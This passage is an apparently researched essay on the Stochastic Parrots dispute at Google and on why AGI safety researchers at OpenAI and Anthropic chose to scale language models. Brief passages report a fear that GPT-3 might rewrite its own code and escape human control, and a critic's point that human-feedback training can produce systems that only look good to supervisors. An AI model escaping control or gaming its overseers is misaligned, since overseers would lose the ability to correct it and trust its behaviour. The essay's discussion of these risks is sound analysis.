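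None of this strictly refutes the 2022 forecast, which covered only training and assumed that everyone would follow good practice. But it does support the broader warning that energy use would become a serious problem for this line of research, and the remark that running models could use more energy than training them seems to have been right. Still, the IEA expects data centres to cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

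The warning about cost has held up best. Strubell and colleagues worried about academics who couldn't afford $145,000 for hardware. In 2025 five technology companies together invested more than $400 billion, a total pushed up mostly by data centres, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026.

The claim about who suffers is harder to check. In November 2026, Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in much the same terms as Bender and colleagues that people should not have to accept higher bills, more pollution and deeper inequality now in return for promises about the future. But the conflicts the IEA describes are mostly local, over electricity prices and new construction. Nobody has yet measured how much of the damage reaches the Maldives or Sudan.

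The call for disclosure has largely failed. The IEA still asks technology companies for more systematic reporting, and the Harvard team had to work partly from satellite images.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* offers a possible reason why the 2020 attack seemed to recover so little memorised text. Models may have been repeating far more of their training text than anyone could confirm. The researchers who carried out the 2020 attack first had to look for matches with a search engine, and then needed OpenAI's help to check them against the real dataset. When a developer neither publishes its training text nor offers that kind of help, outsiders have no reliable way to find out what a model has memorised about them.

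## The dispute at Google over the Stochastic Parrots paper

The Stochastic Parrots paper reports no new experiments, and its writers did not expect trouble. Mitchell thought readers would find it boring, according to Simonite's (2021) *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, the fullest account of the affair. Less than five months after the paper was submitted, neither Mitchell nor Gebru worked at Google.

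### The order to withdraw

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two of the company's "responsible AI" teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru and Mitchell's Ethical AI team, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics. That month Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything on the subject, and Bender sent her an outline the next day. Gebru later recalled on the podcast Reimagining the Internet that colleagues had been asking her team for advice about large models, and that she had been answering with Bender's tweets.

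Gebru told Google's communications department about the project, and that October she mentioned the draft to Jeff Dean, the head of research. Dean replied that it wasn't his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". About 30 researchers received the draft for comment. According to Vice, Gebru submitted it for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later. The paper was then submitted to FAccT.

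On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president two levels above Gebru, called her to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, and did not say who had objected. On Thanksgiving Day Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of faults from a document he had been told not to send her. According to her notes, the unnamed reviewers thought the paper treated its topics casually and painted too bleak a picture. They also claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn it or removed the names.

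On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. In the other, sent to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the laboratory that housed her team, she urged her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them, and to think about pressure from outside the company instead. Platformer published this email in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

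Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not accept the conditions and that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

### Resigned or fired

Dean told staff that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google respected "her decision to resign". Google still maintained this in June 2021. Gebru has always said that Google fired her. Mitchell backed her at the time, VentureBeat (2020) reported. According to Vice, Bengio knew of no resignation.

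The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether Gebru resigned or was fired. Gebru wrote that she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them. But she had proposed to settle her departure date later, and Google cut off her account while she was on holiday. According to Vice, California law treats employees as fired if they announce that they will leave at a later date and their employer ends the job at once. "Fired" seems the better word for what happened on 2 December, even though Gebru herself had raised the possibility of leaving.

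### Dean's reasons and the authors' answers

Dean objected to both the way the paper was submitted and its contents. He wrote that it was shared for review one day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks. He also said it ignored too much relevant research, discussing the environmental impact of large models without covering later work on efficiency, and bias without covering recent work on reducing it.

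The complaint about timing is weak. Dean acknowledged in his email that the paper was approved before it was submitted. Colleagues of Gebru answered him in an open letter on 7 December, citing data that showed most of Google's internal reviews took place right before the deadline and 41% took place after it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

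The draft, which was criticized for missing relevant research, had 128 references. It mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued these were not enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru said she and her co-authors had planned to seek comments from people who build large models and people likely to disagree, and still had a document full of feedback to work through. They had more than a month before the final version was due.

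Dean had a point about energy. The 284-tonne estimate was far too high, and Bender's slides for a talk in September 2021 still used it, five months after Google's correction. But "Stochastic Parrots" could not have cited that correction in October 2020, because Google had not yet published it.

Even if Dean was right about every missing citation, authors normally add those in revision. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Simonite could not establish who at Google decided to block it, or why. One employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with the responsible-AI teams that worked more closely with product groups. Google said it had been secretive because managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company.

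### Seven contributors and four names

The published paper lists Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as its authors. McMillan-Major was a graduate student whom Bender had brought in. Shmitchell is Margaret Mitchell. The pseudonym kept her real name off the paper, as Google had demanded, but anyone who knew the field would have recognized her.

Bender's slides from September 2021 name three more contributors: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. All three were on Gebru's team. With them the count comes to seven, which fits Dean's description of a paper by Gebru, "four fellow Googlers" and some outside collaborators. (MIT Technology Review, working from the draft, counted six.)

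Gebru has said that Díaz, who stayed at Google, could not have his name on the paper. He had contributed the point that older Americans write about age discrimination mostly in blog posts, which are underrepresented in the web text that developers collect. Researchers rely on publications to get jobs, so being left off what became one of the best-known papers in the field was a penalty, though a much less visible one than Gebru's.

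### Protest, Mitchell's dismissal and new rules

Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind a large staff protest in 2018, published a petition the day after Gebru's departure. The group condemned "unprecedented research censorship" and demanded that Google examine the case in public. KUNC (2020) reported that more than 200 Google employees and about as many outsiders had signed by that evening. By 15 December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed.

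Some academics refused to review papers from Google. On 16 December the Ethical AI team wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking for an apology and for Gebru's return. The team had lost trust in Kacholia and no longer wanted to report to her, according to Fortune (2020).

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had played a part in Gebru's removal, and she wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021, saying that she had set off a security system. It fired her on 19 February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said that Google had dismissed her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Neither Google nor her lawyers attributed the dismissal to what she had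 written about language models, but it probably would not have happened without the dispute over the paper.

Dean later told staff he was sorry that the company had not handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity". Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and promised researchers firmer guidance on its research priorities. A Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from company lawyers and product teams. This gave more influence to the parts of the company with the most to lose from a critical paper, although Gebru had asked for a more open process.

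Nicholas Carlini, who had led the study of text memorised by GPT-2, had already complained about this kind of editing in a long internal email. Carlini wrote that company lawyers had played down the problems described in another paper on language models and removed its references to Google's technology.

Gebru did not join another technology company. In an interview in Fortune (2022), she said she expected many of the large ones to blacklist her. On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her departure, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its researchers study AI from the perspective of the people and places most likely to be harmed by it. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gebru said she wanted the institute to be "as independent as one can be", so that researchers could keep uncovering harms without persecution.

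### Did Gebru argue against building larger models?

Ellen says Gebru argued against scaling inside Google. Gebru co-wrote a critique of large models while working there, but there is little public evidence for Ellen's stronger claim.

In the summer of 2020, a colleague of Gebru's posted an enthusiastic message to an internal mailing list about a new text-generation system. Gebru warned in reply that such systems were known to produce racist and sexist language. When the others carried on without mentioning her comment, she objected, and a heated argument about sexism and racism at work followed. Her dissent concerned what such a system writes, and nothing in Simonite's account suggests that she told anyone to stop building them.

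On Reimagining the Internet, Gebru recalled colleagues asking "why are we not building the largest models?" and said she couldn't understand the fixation on size. She was speaking years later and did not describe telling them to stop. In a 2022 interview with The Markup, after she had left Google, she said that companies were racing to build larger models "for no reason" and that she wanted to slow them down.

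The emails from Gebru's last days at Google don't support Ellen's case either. Gebru's conditions were about who had reviewed the paper and how Google would review future ones. In her message to the mailing list, she wrote about discrimination and the handling of the paper, and never mentioned language models.

The draft itself is better evidence, because it questioned the need for ever larger models and recommended putting effort elsewhere. Gebru circulated it among Google researchers while others at the company were working on successors to BERT, and sending it to colleagues was a way of arguing with them. But she later described it as a survey that some people would dislike, and Mitchell tried to save it by telling executives that publication would show the company could police itself. That was an argument for tolerating criticism, and an executive could have accepted it without changing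 any plans for larger models.

Gebru opposed scaling from inside Google by questioning its priority and warning about its results. No published account describes her asking managers to cancel or delay a larger model. She may have done so in unreported conversations, but she was not at the September meeting where such a request would have made the most sense. Google published Switch-C the month after she left, and in May 2021 it announced a more central role for language models in its search engine.

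### What dissent cost

The penalties depended heavily on who employed the critic. Gebru lost her job and her team, and the contributors who stayed at Google lost credit for their work. Bender, who had tenure at a university, could give the draft to a journalist and defend it under her own name. She told MIT Technology Review that this showed the value of academic freedom. Alabama Public Radio reported that she also expected a chilling effect on researchers still at Google, who would wonder when the company might suddenly retract some of their work.

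Gebru did not return to Google, and the dispute hurt the company too. FAccT dropped Google as a sponsor, Samy Bengio left for Apple, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. Jeff Dean admitted to a "reputational hit".

Google had accepted some earlier criticism from its Ethical AI team rather than punishing it. The team got Gmail's suggested replies to stop assuming that engineers were men. It also helped persuade the company to offer a face-recognition service that identified only public figures, and only for vetted media customers. Google gave up revenue by doing this, while Microsoft and Amazon sold their services far more widely. Language models were closer to the search business, which may be why the same team got a different reception, but two or three examples are not enough to establish that.

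No one can separate the paper from Gebru's other conflicts with her managers. She had joined the 2018 walkout, helped to circulate a document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams, and hired lawyers in a dispute over a harassment complaint. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors can usually work through managers' objections to a paper, and Gebru doubted that the outcome was only about this one. A less outspoken author might have kept the job, perhaps after agreeing to a milder paper.

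The case also provides little evidence of how common such dissent was, because anyone who saw what happened to Gebru and decided not to write a critical paper would have left nothing for a journalist to find. It is also a poor guide to the experience of AGI safety researchers at other companies, such as those who led OpenAI's scaling work before leaving to found Anthropic.

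## Why AGI safety researchers at the laboratories chose to scale

OpenAI's safety researchers did much of the work of making language models larger, and they regarded it as part of their job. They have given several reasons for scaling, some of which would justify much less of it than OpenAI did.

### Who did what at OpenAI

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI for about five years, the last two or so as vice-president of research. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, probably did the most to set the company's research direction. He traces his confidence in scaling to 2016 or 2017, when Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn".

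According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), the fullest outside account of these years, GPT-2 grew out of two projects. Alec Radford had built GPT-1 and wanted to make it bigger. One of Amodei's safety teams had taught a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which of its attempts they preferred, and Amodei wanted to try the method on a more realistic task. Radford collected a larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of increasingly large models, ending with GPT-2. Jared Kaplan, a close friend of Amodei's from graduate school who worked part-time at OpenAI, led the work on scaling laws.

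GPT-3 was a much bigger bet. As part of its investment, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when a training run on a few dozen chips counted as large. Amodei wanted to train a single model on all of them at once. Hao reports that many colleagues doubted it would work, and that some argued for smaller steps, which they considered more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and the company's other leaders backed him.

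So some people inside OpenAI wanted to scale in smaller steps, but Hao doesn't make clear whether they included safety researchers. If they did, Ellen's claim that only critical AI researchers argued against scaling inside the companies would need correcting, at least on pace.

Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, who co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, later helped found Anthropic. So did Benjamin Mann, the second author of the GPT-3 paper after Brown. By February 2022 the first four had published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* at Anthropic. Their co-authors included Amodei's sister Daniela; Jack Clark, a policy specialist; and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks.

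Safety researchers were not alone in scaling GPT. Ellen acknowledges that Sutskever officially directed the work and that Radford, who led it with Amodei, was not publicly committed to safety. But Geoffrey Irving, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, also took the idea to DeepMind. He moved there in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo on the benefits of scaling language models. According to Hao, DeepMind then put more resources into scaling because of GPT-3.

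The founders' account differs from Hao's mainly in emphasis. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, Amodei calls training with human feedback "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Olah adds that the safety team took on scaling partly because good forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously. Hao also describes Amodei's interest in human feedback, but she writes that after GPT-2 he also came to see scaling as perhaps the fastest path to AGI, and that he wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over its competitors.

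"The whole reason" is probably too strong. The founders said this years later, as the heads of a company that sells large models. But Amodei had already described the motive in 2019, when he told Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". The wish to work on human feedback seems to explain GPT-2 fairly well, but there must have been other reasons for the size of GPT-3.

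### A model able to discuss values

Paul Christiano, Amodei, Brown and others published the human-feedback method in June 2017. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

*R* is the reward model's score for a clip, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers clip *A* to clip *B*. If *A* scores one point higher than *B*, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The system then learns to get high scores. In the 2017 experiments, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and nobody had to define a good backflip.

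The safety researchers hoped to do for human values what they had done for backflips. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. AI might become very powerful without understanding human values, or without even being able to communicate with people.
2. People can't write their values down as a formula, but they can often tell which of two answers is better.
3. A system that learns from human writing has to pick up some of people's unspoken knowledge, so a language model is a good place to start.
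4. GPT-1 was too limited for anyone to have a useful conversation with it, let alone correct its values.
5. Researchers therefore needed a larger model before they could test the method properly.

Ellen thinks the results of this were fairly superficial. Human feedback made GPT polite and useful enough to sell, and any company would have had to do something similar to satisfy customers and regulators. Microsoft, for instance, restricted its Bing chatbot after its behaviour alarmed users in 2023. Ellen also accuses the group of promoting Olah's research into the insides of neural networks as the solution to a problem that their own scaling was making worse. Ellen's criticism comes from a more radical belief that nobody can keep AGI under control for long. If that is true, no amount of safety research could have made up for the lost time, but the people Ellen criticises plainly don't believe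 it.

The Amodeis gave probably the best reply in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), three years before Ellen wrote. They argued that some safety problems don't show up in small models. Asked the same question repeatedly, a small model may start producing nonsense, while a larger one may keep defending a plausible but false answer. Abilities can also appear abruptly. Dario Amodei gave the example of a model with 5 billion parameters that always fails to add three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets them right 70% or 80% of the time, even though prediction error falls smoothly between the two sizes. He thought more powerful systems might change just as suddenly, and wanted to study the effect while it was still harmless.

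That is a good reason to have large models to study, but it doesn't establish how large they need to be. In 2020 Christiano led a project at OpenAI that used human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and their summaries were better than those the posters had written. The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The larger one was between four and five times the size of GPT-2, while GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Researchers could have done much of the early work on human feedback without GPT-3.

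### A lead long enough to delay release

According to Hao, Amodei accepted that scaling could worsen the dangers that OpenAI had warned about when it announced GPT-2. He concluded that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. He thought that if OpenAI didn't train such a model, a less careful competitor might train one first and release it at once. If OpenAI was far enough ahead, it could keep its model private and spend the time making it safer. By this reasoning, using 10,000 chips at once was the cautious choice, because a bigger jump would give OpenAI a longer lead.

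A lead lasts only as long as competitors don't know how to catch up, yet OpenAI published both the scaling laws and its paper on GPT-3. Ellen asks why anyone who wanted to keep competitors from speeding up would tell them how.

The plan also relied on OpenAI's executives to delay release, but they opened the commercial service about two weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out. According to SuperSummary's summary of Hao's book *Empire of AI*, GPT-3's skill at writing code alarmed the safety team, who feared that a program able to write code might rewrite its own and escape human control. The company released GPT-3 anyway and largely overruled the team's later requests for tighter controls. Ellen says that Amodei apparently felt misled by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but thinks Amodei should have expected it.

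A defender of the plan could argue that it failed because the wrong people controlled the release. Anthropic was an attempt to fix this. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, kept it for safety research until public models had nearly caught up. It gave the public access in March 2023, several months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Claude is the one clear case in which members of the group trained a model and held it back as they had intended. But the restraint was brief, and in April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an investor presentation in which Anthropic said it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times more capable than the best at the time.

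Amodei had already described a different strategy in March 2022, when he told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far larger than other laboratories', and should work with models "reasonably close to state of the art". A company that follows closely puts less pressure on its competitors than one that leads, but it has no lead to use for safety work, and gaining such a lead was the reason for making GPT-3 so large.

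### The belief that others would scale anyway

Christiano, who left OpenAI in early 2021, later described how many of his former colleagues reasoned. They thought that the arrival of dangerous AI depended mostly on better hardware and on research outside OpenAI, so the company would delay it only slightly by holding back. They also expected extra time that early to produce little good alignment research, because most of that research would happen once AI was impressive enough to attract people and money. Some worried more about conflict between countries than about AI escaping human control. If all this is right, who builds AGI matters much more than exactly when, and it is better for careful people to lead its development.

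Ellen disputes the first step. Google had invented the Transformer, but even after GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean couldn't persuade its executives to pool the company's computing for one giant model. It is harder to say how long someone else would have taken. In any case, Ellen thinks safety researchers should have looked at GPT-1, refused to go further, and used every means to find allies against scaling.

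One reader replied to Ellen that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, they mainly leave that work to people who don't worry. Progress would also slow, but only a little, and the reader didn't think the delay was worth it. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that worried employees can change what their company does. They couldn't in at least one case, the release of GPT-3, even though they had helped build the model.

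Before GPT-4 came out, Christiano wrote that OpenAI had sped up AI noticeably and hadn't taken the resulting harm seriously enough, but that its critics on the safety forums exaggerated that harm. By then he thought it fairly clear that an organisation focused on the long-term future should not be releasing better systems, and probably should not be developing them.

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay sceptical of the dangers of large language models, offers a less common defence of scaling. It suggests that scaling could delay AGI, because money spent on Transformers might otherwise have gone to approaches more likely to produce dangerous AI, such as reverse-engineering the human neocortex. The essay puts the chance of such a delay at only about 20%, and notes that many in the AI safety community feared the opposite.

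### Hardware overhang

The argument about hardware overhang can make faster progress look safer, which is probably why it has annoyed so many people. A hardware overhang is a stock of unused computing power that would let AI jump ahead suddenly once someone used it. The steps are:

1. Chips improve every year whether or not AI developers use them.
2. If developers hold back, the gap grows between the computation they use and the computation they could use.
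3. Sooner or later someone closes the gap, and AI improves faster than safety researchers or governments can adapt.
4. If developers use the available hardware as it arrives, progress comes in smaller steps, and later progress is slower because each step is expensive.

For example, suppose the computation a given budget buys doubles every two years. A laboratory that always spends its whole budget doubles the size of its largest run every two years. If every laboratory paused for ten years, the next run could be 32 times larger than the last.

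Altman made a version of this argument in 2023, in an essay about OpenAI's plans for AGI. He wrote that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon but develop gradually, partly because less computing power would then be sitting unused. Christiano and Clark were among those who reviewed his draft.

Ellen mainly objects to the first step, because using more hardware increases the demand for it and the industry responds by making more. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production when chips ran short. Ellen adds that a company racing recklessly could give the same excuse. Altman had warned about the overhang, but when chips were scarce he asked the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in manufacturing more. The argument also assumes that someone will build AGI, although governments have banned new technologies before.

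One reader, who also didn't much like the overhang argument, replied that there was little evidence anyone could prevent advances in AI under present economic and political conditions. That answers Ellen's last point, but I know of no good answer to her other points.

In hindsight, Christiano thought the argument had identified a real effect. AI developers had used up computing power earlier, which would slow later progress, and he guessed that this benefit outweighed all the extra work that the safety community of about 2017 would have done with more time. He still considered the argument wrong because he thought faster progress did greater harm in other ways, such as giving the safety community less time to grow. He also suspected that people at OpenAI had believed the argument partly because it suited them.

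The argument's first step was more plausible in 2019, when AI developers bought a small share of the world's chips, than it is now that AI drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. GPT-3 also fit the argument poorly, because going from a few dozen chips to 10,000 is close to the sudden jump it was meant to avoid. Colleagues who wanted to scale gradually could have cited the same argument against Amodei.

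### The case from outside the large laboratories

Some people who took existential risk seriously wanted large models to be available outside the companies. By EleutherAI's own account, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Its volunteers built models with up to 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in early 2022. Leahy had tried to replicate GPT-2 in 2019, but people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him not to release the result, arguing that it would set a bad precedent.

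EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) explains why the group now thought release was right. Researchers need access to a model to study its inner workings, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. The group also argued that because GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe, another model of that size wouldn't either, and researchers could use it to prepare for more dangerous ones. But the group said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it somehow had one, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

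EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that building such a model was fairly simple, and OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. EleutherAI reasoned that the most dangerous actors would be rich enough to build their own models, so secrecy would mostly hinder everyone else. Leahy said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that he especially wanted academics to have access so they could investigate problems such as bias. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman later gave the US Senate a similar account of the group's founding.

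This argument is narrower than OpenAI's, because it defends copying an existing model and gives little reason for building the next one. Still, the group's success is evidence against the plan to lead and delay. Ellen cites Leahy as someone who could train his own version from the methods that Amodei's team had published. Imitators can also reuse the argument that the damage is already done to excuse copying each new, larger model.

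In 2021, Gao explained why he thought language models deserved safety researchers' attention. Kaplan's formula can't hold forever, and Gao described two ways it might fail. Improvement might slow while models were still poor at reasoning, in which case they would never become dangerous, or it might continue almost to the limit.

Gao found the second possibility frightening because a model could become good at reasoning with very little warning. Learning grammar, spelling and the names of towns reduces a model's loss more than learning to reason does, so the model learns those first. It might look unintelligent through many increases in size, then become good at reasoning once it ran out of easier patterns to learn. Gao proposed several ways to prepare, including extracting a representation of human values from a language model, which he gave roughly a 10% chance of working. He had considered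 whether his post might encourage more scaling, but decided that the GPT-3 paper had already done that.

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy writing in a personal capacity, proposed a way to do alignment research on existing models. She was interested in models that might be better than some group of people at a task. GPT-3, for example, had absorbed so much medical text that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue text, so it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. The problem was how to get the best advice it could give, and how people who knew less medicine than the model could tell whether they had succeeded.

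Cotra suggested an experiment that she called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another. In translation, the experts could be people fluent in both French and English, and the less capable group people who know only one of the languages. The experts first train the model with their feedback. Then the less capable group tries to train it equally well without them, for example by splitting the task into parts or getting other models to explain things. Researchers compare the two versions to see how close the less capable group came. That group stands in for humanity in a future where AI is better than everyone.

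Cotra's proposal needed large models, ideally much larger than a billion parameters, but making a model larger did not count as part of the work, so training GPT-4 would not have qualified. She thought scaling could be good or bad depending on who did it and how. She also considered whether impressive results would attract more money to scaling. Companies were spending roughly a hundred times as much on AI as anyone was on this kind of alignment research, so each extra dollar of research would have to attract about a hundred dollars of other investment to speed up AI in the same proportion as it sped up the research. She thought that unlikely but conceded that exciting demonstrations were a real risk.

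One critic replied that the project was doomed if it judged success entirely by human feedback, because it would produce systems that looked good to their supervisors without being good. Sandwiching partly avoids this problem because experts can check the result, but it can't show what happens when no expert is good enough to check.

Ellen's objections barely apply to Cotra's proposal. The proposal shows that someone in 2021 could want to study large models closely and still keep that work separate from building bigger ones. OpenAI's safety team had both studied large models and built bigger ones.

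### Why the group left OpenAI

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that seven people moved to the new company together. She described it as a focused bet on a shared vision of AI research and safety, and her brother Dario called the bet "scaling plus safety".

Dario Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues did not leave OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or a dislike of commercialisation, the two most common explanations. He pointed out that he had built GPT-3 and helped to commercialise it. He cared about how a company did these things, and whether it was cautious and honest and valued safety for more than its use in recruiting. He thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision and better to start a company that others might copy. According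 to The Decoder, he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity and felt that the people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release.

Hao describes a more personal quarrel. Amodei and others complained to board members that Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say. They thought running a company this way could one day be catastrophic. Hao accepts that safety was a real issue but argues that power was too, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. She thinks Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI more in style than in substance. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 disputes that she is reliable about the company, and says he would have quit if he shared Ellen's view of it.

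These accounts disagree about why the group left, but none attributes the departure to OpenAI training larger models. In Fortune (2023), Amodei said that the people who left believed that models would keep improving with more computation, and that scaling was not enough without safety work. Hao reports that the scaling laws made them hurry, because training a leading model was going to cost more every year and anyone who wanted to start a competitor had to do it soon.

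Christiano later wrote that plenty of safety-focused people at OpenAI had pushed back on decisions that sped up AI, and that this was ultimately related to many of the departures, though not directly to his own. He didn't say which decisions. He could have meant releasing GPT-3 commercially, which drew competitors into the field, or training it. If he meant training it, then some AGI safety researchers did argue against scaling from within OpenAI.

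Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both prominent supporters of AGI safety research, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the safety forums, declined to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans. Tallinn later said it was fair to criticize him for funding something he feared, but he thought the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere.

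In late 2022, according to the conversation Anthropic published, Amodei and Christiano discussed whether to cap scaling at a certain point until researchers had solved particular safety problems. A single temporary cap seemed strange to them, so they replaced it with a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and safety measures. Anthropic adopted such a policy, called a Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

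## AGI safety researchers who objected to OpenAI's scaling

People who feared existential risk were criticizing OpenAI before it had trained its first GPT. Within a week of its launch in December 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether AI should be open. He argued that if nobody knows how to align a very powerful system, giving it to everyone only increases the number of people who can cause a disaster with it. Most of the objections over the next six years built on this worry about openness and competition. Few were about the size of models, and almost all came from people outside OpenAI.

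### Hoffman and MIRI, 2017–2018

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, its largest grant up to then, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Benjamin Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) treats it as a puzzle that good people trying to reduce AI risk funded the thing most likely to increase it.

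Hoffman considered two cases. In the first, OpenAI's research leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. DeepMind used to have a comfortable lead, so it could stop to check its work. Once it has a close rival, each laboratory trusts itself more than the other and has a reason to skip safety steps so that it reaches superintelligence first. Because OpenAI publishes its methods, more competitors can appear, some of whom may care less about safety.

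If OpenAI's research has little to do with superintelligence, sharing it does no direct harm, and Hoffman even thought it would be good for the world. But the company would still draw money, attention and recruits away from people working on alignment, because anyone who heard about AI safety would hear about OpenAI first.

Hoffman considered the second case more likely, though the first now looks much closer to what happened. The essay predates GPT-1, so it isn't an objection to scaling language models in particular. But it suggests how people in the AI-risk community felt in private. Hoffman had talked to many of them and found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

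MIRI had no large models to publish, but it applied the worry about openness to its own research. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) told supporters of its decision "to default to nondisclosure on new results", meaning that MIRI would keep results internal unless it saw a reason to release them.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) what MIRI was working on and why it was in a hurry. He thought AGI was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if developers built it by brute force, with techniques that are hard to interpret. Many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step, but would be transparent from the start. A method that general could help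 anyone build powerful AI, so MIRI had reason to keep the work secret. Even before releasing a piece of mathematics about logic and probability, MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous, according to Anna Salamon, a board member.

The policy put MIRI at odds with OpenAI, which published the scaling laws 14 months later, but it bound only MIRI's own staff. Salamon also described the institute as mostly leaving politics and outreach to others. And MIRI did not want AI research to end. Soares wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping humanity out. (He also reported that MIRI had had significant financial success over the past year, which doesn't fit well with Hoffman's fear that OpenAI would starve such organisations of money, although Hoffman was thinking of the long run.)

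### The LessWrong question of August 2020

On 11 August 2020, two months after OpenAI opened its GPT-3 service, a user of LessWrong, the older and broader sister site of the Alignment Forum, asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk. Friends had been asking the user about this since GPT-3 came out, but the user could find only one earlier discussion, from three years before, and wondered whether it was "a debate we failed to have".

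Ben Pace, who helped run the site, came closest to objecting to scaling itself. Pace thought OpenAI could easily have a negative effect because it seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, and by a different route from DeepMind's, which would make AGI arrive sooner in some possible futures. But Pace was impressed by OpenAI's caution about releasing models and its cap on investors' profits, and was glad that it supported Christiano and Olah. Pace added that this opinion wasn't robust.

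Vaniver, a former MIRI employee, doubted that there was a clear answer to whether OpenAI was increasing risk. The answer could depend on whether the alternative was OpenAI vanishing along with its staff or closing and leaving them to find jobs elsewhere. Indirect effects are also hard to foresee. If DeepMind's existence had prompted people to found OpenAI, and OpenAI then succeeded in building safe AI where DeepMind would have failed, DeepMind would deserve some of the credit.

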